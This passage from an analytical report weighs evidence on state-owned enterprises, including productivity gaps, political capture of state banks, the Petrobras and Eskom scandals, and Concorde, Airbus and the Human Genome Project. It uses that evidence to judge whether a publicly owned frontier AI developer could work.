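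Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring more than financial performance. *State-Owned Enterprises in Developed Market Economies* (Del Bo, Florio and colleagues, 2025) surveys two decades of comparisons, covering innovation, expansion abroad and environmental performance as well as profitability and productivity. It uses welfare economics, which judges a firm by its effects on everyone, not only its owners.

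### How much the state owns, and how directly

Sanchez-Navarro divided the state firms by the size of the government's stake. The table shows how far each group fell short of similar private firms.

| State's stake | Revenue per worker | Profit margin | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24.9% | 17% lower | 2.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| 25–49.9% | 20% lower | 3.3 points lower | 3.1 points lower |
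| 50–99.9% | 32% lower | 4.1 points lower | 4.2 points lower |
| 100% | 35% lower | 8.6 points lower | 6.1 points lower |

Profit margins rise most between firms with no private shareholders and firms with some. Private shareholders may restrain politicians, because they lose money whenever the firm does a minister a favour. Or private investors may buy into the better firms and leave the worst ones wholly to the state.

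Lazzarini and Musacchio's results are less clear. In their simple comparison of twins, firms in which the state held a minority stake did no better than those in which it held a majority. After recessions and elections, though, the minority-owned firms lost ground only in revenue per worker. Governments can still put pressure on firms in which they hold a minority stake. In 2010 Renault, in which the French state was a minority shareholder, dropped plans to move production abroad after President Nicolas Sarkozy objected in public.

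Distance from government also seems to help. Among firms with state shareholders, those that the state owned through another company brought in 28% more revenue per worker than those it owned directly. With three or more companies in between, the figure was 63%. Sanchez-Navarro treats distance as a rough measure of autonomy. If that is right, the result is encouraging for a chartered corporation that ministers can't instruct. But a firm several steps from a ministry is often the subsidiary of a large commercial group, while a firm that a town council owns directly may run local buses, so their revenue per worker would probably differ even without political interference.

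### Ownership or competition?

States often own monopolies, so comparing state firms with private ones can mean comparing monopolies with competitive firms. To separate the effects of ownership and competition, Sanchez-Navarro sorted industries into three groups. Competitive industries, such as food or textiles, have few barriers to entry. In natural monopolies, such as power transmission or water, one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Industries such as gas extraction and air travel fall in between. Two-thirds of the state firms were in competitive industries, where the economic reasons for state ownership are weakest.

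State firms' profit margins were 6.9 points below those of private firms in competitive industries, 6.0 points below in the mixed group and only 2.3 points below in natural monopolies. Sanchez-Navarro had expected state firms to do best in competitive industries, where rivals should force them to keep up and they have fewer public duties. But a monopoly can make a profit even if it is badly run, because its customers can't leave. The gap in revenue per worker was smallest in competitive industries, at 33%, compared with 41% in the mixed group and 46% in natural monopolies, perhaps because water companies and post offices have duties that need many workers and bring in little money.

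Competition therefore seems to reveal the weaknesses of state firms more than it fixes them. Two older studies cited by Sanchez-Navarro compared public and private providers operating side by side. In Australia in the 1970s, the private transcontinental airline carried more mail and passengers per employee than the state one. In places with both public and private rubbish collectors, the private ones were cheaper. These are small cases, but a public option in AI would similarly have a public developer operating alongside private labs.

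Profits can also make a state firm look more efficient than it is. *Quality of institutions and productivity of State-Invested Enterprises* (Castelnovo, Del Bo and Florio, 2018) cites a 2014 study for the OECD in which partly state-owned companies generally had higher returns than private ones in airlines, electricity, mining, oil and gas, and telecommunications. Some of these companies may have been well run, but others may have owed their returns to protection from rivals, as many of the Chinese companies on *Fortune*'s list of the world's largest firms do.

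State firms can also affect their competitors. Merlevede and Muylle found that in industries where state firms were more prominent, private firms were less productive and their productivity grew more slowly, although just as many firms entered and left. Subsidised state firms may take customers and staff from more productive companies. But states may also stay longest in industries that are already declining, in which case the slow growth came first. The finding gives some reason to doubt that a public AI developer would push private labs to improve, but it's too uncertain to count as evidence that the opposite would happen.

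### Better governments, better firms

Castelnovo and colleagues chose telecommunications because phone companies use much the same technology everywhere and state and private companies compete in many countries. They studied about 350 of the largest companies, from the European Union and more than 60 other countries, between 2007 and 2015. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces beyond what would be expected from its workers and equipment. They accounted for regulation and competition, and used the exact share of each firm that the state owned, whereas most studies only sort firms into state and private.

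On average, more state ownership went with lower productivity. The gap was widest in countries with weak institutions, while in some countries with particularly good ones, more state ownership went with higher productivity. Castelnovo and colleagues argue that good government matters more for state firms because, although honest courts and officials help every company, the government also appoints state firms' managers. If it gives those jobs to friends, it will damage its own companies far more than others.

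*Quality of institutions* also reports a correlation, and well-governed countries differ from others in many ways. For instance, they may have sold their worst phone companies earlier. Still, the result fits Lazzarini and Musacchio's finding that the effect of elections on majority-owned firms disappeared in advanced economies. It fits less well with their finding that the recession effect remained. *Towards a framework to understand the relative performance of state-owned firms* (2020), a theoretical paper, also predicts that better governance helps state firms everywhere. It predicts that they will beat private firms only where governance is strong and the state is committed to economic development and gives its firms better resources than private ones can get.

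State firms' performance depends on the party in power as well as on institutions. Esade's *Can politics harm firm performance around the world?* reports that in Aguilera and colleagues' data, with more than 1.8 million yearly observations of firms, state firms' financial returns were better under right-wing governments and worse under left-wing ones. When other parties could block the government's plans, returns were higher under left-wing governments and lower under right-wing ones. The researchers think right-wing governments want state firms to behave like businesses, while left-wing ones use them for social goals, and that opponents with a veto push both towards a compromise.

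If state-owned firms earn less because they pursue public goals, part of their "underperformance" is something voters chose. Norway's government made its state firms put more women on their boards three years before it required this of private firms, and the partly state-owned Dutch bank ABN AMRO stopped lending to tobacco and coal-mining companies. A study of returns measures only the financial effect of such decisions.

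### What carries over to an AI developer

The profit comparisons are of little use for judging frontier AI developers. Private labs have been losing more money than most state firms could, so a loss-making public developer wouldn't stand out. Revenue per worker would be an even worse measure, because a public developer that gave schools free access to its models would score badly for providing a public service. A fair comparison would measure how capable and reliable a model each developer built with the same money and computing power. None of the studies above measures anything similar.

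The recession results are more useful because they show that majority state-owned firms did worst when they had to change quickly, even in rich countries. A frontier AI developer has to change quickly all the time. It may need to abandon a costly training method or move most of its chips to another team within weeks, and a minister who had announced the old project would have reason to object. The comparison isn't exact, since the main obstacle for state firms in a recession was probably layoffs, and an AI developer has far fewer workers for its size than a railway.

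The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the US government is so small that Sanchez-Navarro would have classified the company as private. If the public held half the shares, as Senator Sanders proposed, OpenAI would be among the majority-owned firms, whose revenue per worker was about a third lower than that of private ones. But his bill would have an independent commission vote the shares, and few firms in the data are likely to have had a similar arrangement. The minority-owned firms did better partly because private shareholders still ran them, and a government that wanted control over safety would be trying to change that.

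The telecom findings are somewhat encouraging for countries with honest and capable governments, but phone companies mostly buy proven equipment from suppliers. A frontier developer has to invent what it sells, so a government that can run a phone company well may not be able to run an AI developer well.

Selection would matter most if a government acquired its AI developer by rescuing one, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest it should if investors abandon the labs. The public developer would start as a company that had failed and, very likely, lost some of its best researchers. If it later fell behind its rivals, people would blame public ownership for a weakness that existed before the takeover. A government that built a developer from scratch would avoid this problem, but it would still have to be willing to close the developer if it failed, and the European data suggest that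 governments often aren't.

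## Who captures state-owned enterprises, and how?

Some of the profit that state firms fail to earn reaches the public as lower prices or steadier jobs, and some goes to people who steer the firm for their own benefit. Politicians can do this because they choose who runs the firm, managers and staff because they know more about the business than their supervisors, and suppliers because an overpriced contract leaves them with money to share. In the worst cases all these groups work together, but research on state banks shows fairly clearly what politicians do.

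### Politicians and state banks

Akin and Ozsoy (2023) cite a count of more than 900 public banks worldwide, with assets of nearly $49 trillion. Banks suit politicians who want to do favours because outsiders can't easily tell whether a loan was sound, losses appear only when the loan falls due, and a bank can lend to any industry. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, gives these reasons for expecting more political interference in banks than in other state firms, then tests whether state banks lend more in election years.

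Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries (fewer in two small ones) from 1994 to 2000, and counted a bank as state-owned if a government controlled at least 20% of it. In simplified form, the equation is

loan growth = a × E + b × (E × S) + controls + error

where E is 1 in a year when the country elects its head of government, S is 1 for a state bank, and loan growth is a share of the bank's total assets the year before. The controls include each bank's usual rate of lending, so the equation compares a bank with itself in other years. The number b shows how much more state banks' lending changes in an election year than private banks' lending does.

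In the 19 emerging economies, private banks' loan growth in election years was lower than usual by about 3.1% of assets, while state banks' was higher by about 2.4%. A state bank with $10 billion in assets therefore lent about $550 million more than if it had behaved like a private one. Dinç puts the effect at about 11% of a state bank's total loans. More than half of the gap came from private banks lending less. They may have been nervous about the result, but their lending didn't jump the following year, as it should have if they had only been waiting.

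The gap remained when Dinç allowed for economic growth, inflation and government deficits. It was less certain in other samples of banks, and in two of them it could have been due to chance. Dinç found no sign of it in the 17 developed economies, and Lazzarini and Musacchio's election effect also disappeared in advanced economies. Dinç's measures of institutional quality didn't explain why developed economies differed, so better courts and parliaments may not be the reason. Another possible reason is that many state banks in rich countries belong to regional governments, which may care more about local elections than national ones.

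Dinç's data didn't show who received the extra loans. Khwaja and Mian (2005), in *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?*, could identify the borrowers in Pakistan, using central bank records of every corporate loan from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. They counted a firm as politically connected if a director's name matched that of a candidate in the 1993 or 1997 elections. About 23% of firms were connected, and they received 37% of the lending.

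Khwaja and Mian found that politically connected firms' loans were 45% larger than those of similar firms, and their default rates were 50% higher. State banks accounted for the whole difference. At those banks, connected firms' default rate was 11 percentage points higher than other firms', while at private banks it was slightly lower. To check whether connected firms simply wanted more credit, the researchers looked at firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank. State banks still favoured the connected ones by about 29%. When a firm's politician won a seat, the firm moved some of its borrowing from private banks to state banks.

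The government appointed each state bank's chairman, president and board, and the board controlled staff appointments and dismissals. A loan officer who refused a politician's request risked a transfer to a worse post, and one who agreed could hope for promotion. The bank survived the bad loans because it could rely on the government to cover its losses.

The favouritism towards politicians' firms appeared only at state banks that were supposed to run commercially. State banks with an explicit social purpose, such as lending to farmers or small businesses, showed none, although their overall default rate was higher. This counts against the argument that politicians' firms were doing useful work that private banks wouldn't fund. The favouritism was also weaker where more people voted in the politician's constituency, which suggests that voters can restrain it.

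Khwaja and Mian estimate that this lending cost Pakistan between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year. The higher figure assumes that the defaulted money produced nothing beyond the book value of what it bought, and they call their estimates speculative.

Private banks do political favours too. Researchers writing for the World Bank found that private banks in Mexico lend to connected firms in exchange for favours from politicians, and that the banks' net gain is about 1.6% of annual net income. They put the economic loss from the extra bad loans at 0.004% of GDP. Khwaja and Mian's figure for a similar loss in Pakistan is 0.15% to 0.3%, roughly 40 to 75 times as large. The two countries differ in many ways besides who owns their banks, but the gap suggests that private owners limit how much money they will lose to help a politician.

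Politicians also influence private banks through regulation. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) found that governments in 21 emerging markets were much less likely to close or take over a failing private bank before an election than after one.

### Managers, suppliers and Petrobras

If a private owner pays 20% too much for a refinery, the owner loses the money. The officials who oversee a state-owned company don't lose their own money, so they have less reason to check, and they know far less about refineries than the company's managers do. Suppose a job is worth 100. The suppliers can agree that one will bid 120 and the others will bid more, and the winner can give 3 to the managers who let it happen. The supplier keeps an extra 17 and the company loses 20. The size of the bribes is therefore a poor measure of the damage, which can be many times larger.

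Something similar happened at Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, from at least 2004 to 2012. In a 2018 agreement with the US Department of Justice that let it avoid prosecution, Petrobras accepted a detailed account of the scheme as true. A company seeking to settle has some reason to blame individuals, but the account also implicates its board.

According to the agreement, political parties influenced the appointment of four heads of division, who sat on the executive board just below the board of directors. Contractors typically paid executives, politicians and parties bribes totalling 1% to 3% of a contract's value. The scheme generated more than $2 billion for corrupt payments, of which over $1 billion went to politicians and parties.

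The agreement describes how this worked at Abreu e Lima, a refinery in northeastern Brazil. Before Petrobras invited bids for two contracts, the refinery's general manager told a contractor about their size and initial values. The contractor took this information to a meeting of its competitors, who chose a pair of winners and agreed that the pair would submit the lowest bid. The contracts were worth more than R$4.67 billion. The winners then paid R$15 million to a political party, R$15 million to one head of division, and R$30 million to another head of division and a manager. Together, these payments came to about 1.3% of the contracts' value. When a politician complained about his share, the first head of division assured him that there would be other opportunities.

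The contractors disguised the bribes as costs such as consultancy fees. Petrobras recorded the inflated price as the refinery's value, so the stolen money appeared in its accounts as an asset.

Some favours did not involve a bribe to an executive. In about 2007 a government minister with some oversight of Petrobras pressed one head of division to settle a campaign debt of about R$50 million that the minister's party owed to a bank. Two executives arranged for Petrobras to hire a ship operator affiliated with the bank, without competitive bidding, even though a better-qualified company was available. Neither executive took any money for it, so an investigator who looked only for payments to executives would have missed the deal.

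Petrobras lacked adequate financial controls because some of the executives responsible for them were part of the bribery scheme and deliberately failed to set them up. The company did too little to check its suppliers or to prevent staff from changing cost estimates after bids came in, inviting unqualified bidders and awarding contracts directly. Its shares traded in New York, so US securities law applied. Three division heads signed false statements that its US filings were accurate, and in 2010 the company raised nearly $70 billion from investors while the bribery continued. Some directors knew that contractors were corrupt and did nothing, and two helped to arrange bribes. In one case, executives directed illicit money to try to stop a parliamentary inquiry into Petrobras contracts.

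The federal police exposed the scheme from outside the company, in an investigation known as Operation Car Wash. The main informants were a former Petrobras executive and a black-market money dealer who had both signed plea bargains, according to Euro2day's *Petrobras puts corruption loss at $2bn*. The chief executive and five other senior executives resigned in February 2015, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrobras reports $2.1 billion write-down after anticorruption probe* (2015).

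The cost of corruption at Petrobras is hard to measure. MercoPress' *Petrobras reveals extent of its losses because of corruption and mismanagement* (2015) gives the company's own figure of R$6.19 billion (about $2.1 billion). Fortune's *Petrobras takes 17 billion hit on scandal promises normality* (2015) reports a total write-down of R$50.8 billion ($16.8 billion) for 2014, but that overstates the cost of corruption because falling oil prices and weak demand also contributed. Petrobras attributed about R$31 billion of the write-down to refineries, mainly because it had postponed Abreu e Lima and a petrochemical complex near Rio de Janeiro.

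The smaller figure probably understates the cost. The agreement describes how a division head who was taking bribes rushed the Rio complex so much that purchasing sometimes began without adequate technical designs. That probably cost far more than the bribes. Petrobras also agreed to pay more than $850 million in penalties, according to the US Department of Justice.

The prosecutions have not held up well in court. In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court quashed the corruption convictions of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who is now president again, ruling that the court that tried him lacked jurisdiction and that the judge was biased (The Brazilian Report). In September 2023 it excluded all the evidence from plea deals with executives of the construction company Odebrecht (DW). Transparency International Brazil's *Brazil's implementation of the OECD Convention* (2026) found that courts had since annulled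 convictions, even in some cases where defendants had confessed, and returned seized assets. A few cases continue, and *Lava Jato Court Sentences Three Over Petrobras Bid-Rigging* (Fonseca, 2026) reported that three executives were sentenced in July to between 12 and 14 years.

The government's choice of directors is still in dispute. In November 2026 a court voided the appointments of three Petrobras board members because of irregularities in their nomination (Ribeiro, 2026, *Justiça declara nulas nomeações de três conselheiros da Petrobras*).

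### Eskom

At Petrobras, politicians placed executives who then took money from suppliers, whereas at Eskom, the state company that generates most of South Africa's electricity, a supplier helped choose the executives. The Gupta family, whose companies sold coal and services to the state, were close to Jacob Zuma, the country's president from 2009 to 2018. The government replaced most of Eskom's board in December 2014. Three months later the new board suspended four senior executives, and a new chief executive soon arrived from Transnet, the state rail and ports company. A judicial commission led by Raymond Zondo concluded in 2022 that the Guptas had captured Eskom through these changes. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

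In 2015 Eskom refused to improve the terms of its contract with the Optimum coal mine, which belonged to the trading company Glencore and was losing money. It also pursued Glencore for a penalty of about R2 billion. Tegeta, a Gupta company, then bought the mine. Tegeta was short of money to buy it, and in April 2016 Eskom paid it about R659 million in advance for coal. Eskom also paid about R1.6 billion to the consulting firm McKinsey and its local partner Trillian, which had links to the Guptas. McKinsey later returned its share, and a court ordered Trillian to do the same.

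Political parties can own part of a state enterprise's supplier. The investment company of the African National Congress, South Africa's governing party, held 25% of the Hitachi subsidiary that won contracts for boilers at two large Eskom power stations. Hitachi paid $19 million in 2015 to settle a US case about the arrangement.

Eskom's board and its minister had no interest in exposing any of this. Thuli Madonsela exposed much of it as Public Protector, an ombudsman whose independence South Africa's constitution guarantees. Her October 2016 report required President Zuma to set up a commission of inquiry, with a judge the chief justice would choose. Zuma challenged this in court and lost. Journalists published a large set of leaked Gupta emails in 2017, and the commission eventually heard evidence in public.

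The Zondo commission counted about R14.7 billion in Eskom contracts with Gupta-linked companies. Not all of that was lost, since Eskom did receive some of the coal. Eskom also had other serious problems, including years of low electricity prices and two new power stations that ran far over budget. Capture therefore explains only part of the R254 billion in Eskom debt that the government agreed to take over in 2023, but it also removed experienced managers when the company most needed them.

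### Why Norway's oil company did better

Equinor, known as Statoil until 2018, is an oil company like Petrobras. The Norwegian state owns 67% of it, and it also awards very large contracts for offshore work, but no scheme has come to light in which Norwegian political parties took a share of the money from those contracts.

A stock-market listing can't explain the difference, because both Statoil and Petrobras had shares trading in New York. Having a regulator separate from the company, which people often credit in Norway's case, did not prevent the scheme of 2004 to 2012 in Brazil. Norway set up its petroleum regulator in 1972, alongside Statoil, and Brazil created one under a law of 1997. An oil regulator supervises exploration and production and has no particular reason to check who wins a contract to build a refinery.

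Appointments look more important. Norway keeps ministers and the officials who manage its shares off Equinor's board. In Brazil, Dilma Rousseff, then a government minister, chaired Petrobras's board for most of the scheme, although she denied knowing about it. But Norway was less strict early on, when Equinor was called Statoil. The company's first chief executive, Arve Johnsen, was a Labour Party politician, yet it avoided anything like Petrobras's scheme.

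Norway also had honest courts, a professional civil service and a competitive press before it found oil. A comparison of two countries can't separate the effects of these institutions from those of its rules about boards. Statoil's conduct abroad suggests that the setting mattered. Its managers weren't immune to corruption. In 2002 and 2003 the company paid millions of dollars to a consultant to win influence with an Iranian official. But the chairman and the chief executive resigned within weeks of a Norwegian newspaper reporting the deal in September 2003, while the Petrobras scheme lasted at least eight years.

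Norwegian politicians worried that Statoil was becoming too powerful. From 1985 they sent a large part of the income from its oil fields directly to the state, which left the company with less money for anyone to divert.

Statoil avoided corruption in Norway, but it was still inefficient and lost large sums without bribery. Its chief executive, Arve Johnsen, lost his job after a refinery project at Mongstad went billions of kroner over budget in the 1980s, and the company, now called Equinor, later lost more than $20 billion in the United States.

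### How common is capture?

Famous scandals are weak evidence about ordinary state firms. The OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption* draws on a 2017 survey of 347 directors, executives and other senior staff at 213 state firms in 34 countries. Of the respondents, 42% reported corrupt or other irregular practices in their company in the previous three years, and at least one respondent did so in 49% of the companies. "Irregular practices" is a broad category that includes theft and breaches of data protection, so the figures don't mean that nearly half of state firms are as corrupt as Petrobras was.

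| Sector | Respondents reporting corrupt or irregular practices |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 63% |
| Mining | 50% |
| Postal services | 45% |
| Energy | 42% |
| Transport and logistics | 42% |
| Agriculture and fishing | 36% |
| Banking and finance | 33% |
| Information and communication technology | 33% |

The technology sector, which is closest to AI, is at the bottom of the table, though some of these groups have just over ten people.

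Of the witnesses surveyed, 69% said ordinary employees had been involved, 42% mentioned middle managers, 25% senior managers and 14% public officials. This suggests that much of the trouble is everyday abuse by staff. One European state hospital listed unqualified recruits, pointless business trips and biased bonuses among its own risks. But the survey may undercount politicians, because an employee stealing equipment is easier to spot than a minister exerting influence by phone. Problems were reported by 36% of executives, compared with 45% of the heads of audit, compliance and legal departments, perhaps because the executives knew less or had more to hide.

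Respondents reported problems less often at firms with a public-policy purpose than at purely commercial ones (36% against 49%). This fits Khwaja and Mian's finding about banks with a social purpose and is mildly encouraging for a public developer with a clear mission. Procurement rules also seem to matter. Among respondents at firms with their own purchasing rules, 44% reported problems where government procurement rules also applied, against 59% where they didn't.

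The survey has no private comparison group, so it can't show whether state ownership makes corruption more likely. The OECD cites a 2015 survey in which 33% of people in private, public and non-profit organisations had observed misconduct, but warns that the two surveys' results aren't directly comparable.

Some studies that compare state-owned and private firms find more bribery in the private ones. Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, used World Bank surveys of firms in 105 countries, taken between 2006 and 2010. Each additional percentage point of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year. This relationship can't hold at higher levels of state ownership, because the average firm paid $2,746, which a 22% state stake would reduce to nothing. The result was strong only in Europe and Central Asia, and it disappeared when they measured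 bribes as a share of sales. They also describe an earlier study of former communist countries, in which new private firms paid bribes more often than state-owned and privatised ones. The other research they review has mixed findings.

These surveys cover bribes that firms pay to officials, whereas at Petrobras and Eskom, private companies bribed people inside the state firm. A state firm may pay fewer bribes because it already has connections in government, yet suppliers may still have much to gain from bribing its staff. The evidence on private firms therefore doesn't contradict the OECD's, and neither shows which kind of ownership is less corrupt overall.

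### What capture of an AI developer would look like

A frontier developer is usually short of chips, so someone must decide who gets computing power, early access to new models or a discount. A minister could ask for these on behalf of a friendly company, much as Pakistani politicians obtained loans. The favour would be harder to detect than a bad loan, which eventually goes into default, because computing time given to the wrong company just gets used up. Publishing who received what, and at what price, would help outsiders check for favouritism.

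Suppliers would probably capture a public AI developer mainly through contracts, because data centres, power and chips take most of a developer's money. Managers can also use the race to release new models as an excuse to skip competitive bidding, and haste contributed to the problems at Petrobras's complex near Rio. Where only one or two companies can supply the best chips, they can charge high prices without bribing anyone. Suppliers of buildings and electricity have more competitors, so they have more reason to pay for an advantage.

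An AI developer has few jobs to hand out, so a politician would gain more from choosing a handful of people at the top, such as the director and the heads of safety testing and purchasing. The parties that captured Petrobras needed only four division heads to do it. Staff could also capture a developer by themselves, for example by using computing power for research that helps their careers, and their supervisors might be unable to tell.

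A state-owned AI developer could do politicians a favour that an oil company cannot, by changing how its model behaves. A politician could ask for kinder answers about the government's record, or for the model to avoid discussing a scandal. Ministers have put similar pressure on broadcasters over their news. No payment is needed, and a few people could make the change during training, among many legitimate adjustments. The owners of a private lab could also change their model's behaviour for their own reasons.

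Outsiders would have one advantage, because they could question the model themselves. Every month, they could ask the public model and private ones the same political questions, and see whether the public model's answers become friendlier to the government as an election approaches. Dinç's comparison of state and private banks used the same method. This test would need a stable set of questions and several elections to give a clear result, and it wouldn't catch a bias that was there from the start.

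## Can states and their champions build frontier technology?

Since a frontier AI developer has to invent its product, it may have less in common with banks, oil companies and utilities than with the aircraft, computer and scientific projects that governments have backed since the 1960s. For each project, we can ask what the state owned or paid for, whether the product worked, whether anyone who was free to refuse it chose to use it, and who gained.

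### Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build a supersonic airliner together. The two governments paid for the development, and the work went to a French state company, Sud Aviation, and to the British Aircraft Corporation, then a private company.

Concorde worked, but hardly any airlines bought it. It flew at twice the speed of sound, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours and carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973 and most of the others followed. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, had only about 100 seats, and made a sonic boom that kept it from flying at full speed over land. The manufacturers built 20, and only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which were both state-owned at the time. Development cost roughly ten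 times the first estimate, though inflation accounts for part of that.

Britain's new Labour government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause and France could have sued for damages. The United States was also paying for a supersonic airliner, designed by Boeing, but Congress stopped the money in 1971 before a prototype had flown. The American government lost much less than the British and French governments because it had kept the right to stop.

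Taxpayers paid nearly all the cost, but most of the benefit went to rich passengers and to the engineers, who took what they had learned to later projects.

### Airbus

Airbus was one of those later projects, and some Europeans now want an "Airbus for AI". In 1967 France, Germany and Britain agreed to develop a large airliner for short routes. Britain's government pulled out two years later, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed to make the wings. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between Aérospatiale, which the French state owned, and a group of private German firms. Spanish and British companies joined later.

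The governments lent Airbus much of the development money as "launch aid", which Airbus repays through a charge on each aircraft it sells. The governments don't get their money back if a model sells badly, but they can earn a profit if it sells well.

The original agreement for the Airbus A300 called for 300 seats and a new Rolls-Royce engine. Roger Béteille, the technical director, and his colleagues decided that airlines wouldn't want such a large aircraft. They cut it to about 250 seats, which let them use an existing American engine. Béteille also made English the working language because the customers spoke it.

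The A300 entered service in 1974 and worked well, but Airbus won no new orders for well over a year in the mid-1970s. Then Eastern Air Lines, a private American company, tried four A300s almost free for six months and ordered 23 in 1978. The smaller A320, which entered service in 1988, became one of the best-selling airliners ever, and Airbus has delivered more aircraft than Boeing in most years since 2003.

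Airbus gave airlines a second strong supplier and brought skilled jobs to the countries that built its aircraft. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, both American, lost sales. The World Trade Organization later ruled that some of the launch aid for Airbus broke its subsidy rules, as did some American support for Boeing. It is harder to say whether European taxpayers benefited overall, since that depends on what airlines would have paid for aircraft without Airbus.

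### France's computer champion

French computing went much worse. In 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. Around the same time, the US government held up the export of a powerful computer that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which was meant to give France its own computer industry.

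The French state arranged a merger of smaller firms into the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). Private industrial groups owned CII, but it depended on state research money and orders, which made it a national champion rather than a state-owned enterprise. Its first large machines were American designs made under licence. Its own later models worked, but they sold mainly to French public bodies, which the government had pushed to buy French. CII never seriously threatened IBM, even in France.

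The French state created CII to make France less dependent on American suppliers. In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance called Unidata. Two years later a new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, abandoned the alliance and merged CII with the French arm of Honeywell, an American company that had taken over General Electric's computer business.

The merged company, named Bull, became state-owned in 1982. By the early 1990s it was losing billions of francs a year, and the state put in more than 10 billion francs of new capital, an example of a soft budget constraint. The government then sold the company in stages. In 2025 the state agreed to buy back what was left of its supercomputer business, which France still needs for its nuclear weapons.

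The Plan Calcul did fund something valuable. It founded a research institute, now called Inria, where Louis Pouzin's team built an experimental network called Cyclades in the 1970s. Cyclades sent data in small, independent packets, a method that influenced the designers of the internet. But France's telephone administration preferred another system, and the money for Cyclades ran out. The state didn't use the idea it had funded, partly because it failed to recognise what its own researchers had done.

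### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project is the nearest thing to a direct race between a public developer and a private one. It began in 1990 and aimed to determine the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA by 2005. Its money came mainly from the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, that intended to do the job in three years. The public project soon moved its deadline forward to 2003 and added plans for an early rough draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project finished in April 2003.

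The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion and Celera spent about $300 million, but this often-cited gap isn't a fair measure of efficiency. The public money also paid for maps, tools and the genomes of other species, and Celera used the public project's data in its own draft of the human genome.

From 1996 the public laboratories followed the "Bermuda rules", which required them to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A laboratory that didn't comply could expect this to count against its next grant application. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew that the public project would reach the same genes by 2003.

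Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this overlap to measure what Celera's restrictions did to later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera was the first to sequence 1,682. Williams compared them with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year, 2001. The outcomes, measured as of 2009, included how often scientists had linked a gene to a trait or disease and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

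| Outcome | Shortfall for Celera genes | Shortfall as a share of the average gene |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, 2001–2009 | 0.88 fewer | about 40% |
| Any link to a trait, even an uncertain one | 16 points less likely | about 35% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 2.7 points less likely | about 33% |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 2.3 points less likely | about 38% |

If Celera's genes had led to papers and diagnostic tests at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests. But part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising, and scientists had written fewer papers about them even before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the shortfall dropped to between 20% and 30%.

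Williams then followed the same genes over time, which removes any fixed difference between them. In simplified form, the equation is

papers in a year = the gene's usual level + the year's usual level + β × C + error

where C is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 once it is public. The estimate for β was −0.11 papers a year, about 45% of the average. Papers on a gene increased in its first year in the public domain and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had simply been holding back finished work until the restrictions ended, there would have been a brief rush of papers followed by a fall.

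The most convincing comparison is among Celera's own genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene didn't predict its year. Scientists soon published about as many papers a year on one group as on the other, but they continued to know less about the genes that had stayed private for an extra year. The results are consistent with losing a year of research for each year of restriction and never making it up.

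Williams doesn't conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers think its arrival made the public project hurry, and sequencing the whole genome sooner may have been worth more than the lost research. The state could have had both the earlier genome and the research by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data.

The project is good evidence that a public organisation can work at the frontier of a science and that open results are valuable. It is weaker evidence for public ownership itself, because the benefit came from the Bermuda rules. A public AI developer wouldn't provide the same benefit if it sold access to its models on the usual commercial terms, and a private lab might provide it by giving its models away.

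### What the wider evidence adds

These cases are famous because they went very well or very badly, so they can't tell us how state-backed projects usually turn out.

Most comparisons of state-owned and private firms, including those behind the productivity gaps described earlier, measure short-term results. *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises* (Belloc, 2014) reviews the smaller literature on invention. Studies of newly privatised companies found that they spent less on research but produced more and better patents. The studies suggest that the companies moved towards work with clearer commercial uses. They may have been wasting money before, or they may have given up basic research whose value patents don't capture. A public AI developer would have to decide whether its purpose was commercial or basic research.

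Belloc argues that state ownership doesn't in itself make firms less inventive. The paper instead blames weak supervision of managers, protection from competition, corruption and political interference, which often come with state ownership but don't have to. The state may even have advantages, since it can fund research through taxes without expecting revenue from it and can accept risks that would deter private investors. Belloc also cites a model in which listed companies avoid unusual projects because share prices react quickly to bad news, while the owners of unlisted companies can be patient. If that is right, the labs now preparing to list their shares may become more cautious about research.

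This argument rests on theory and other people's studies, with no new data. It also offers limited reassurance to a government deciding what to do, because a government can't separate state ownership from the conditions that usually come with it unless it knows how to remove them. I would read Belloc's four causes as a list of things to fix first.

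## What keeps public broadcasters independent, and what breaks them?

Belloc lists political interference among the things that weaken state firms, and politicians have an especially strong motive to interfere in broadcasting because the news can lose them an election. Public-service broadcasters are the nearest parallel to a chartered corporation. Many are legally promised independence, and enough time has passed to see which governments kept that promise.

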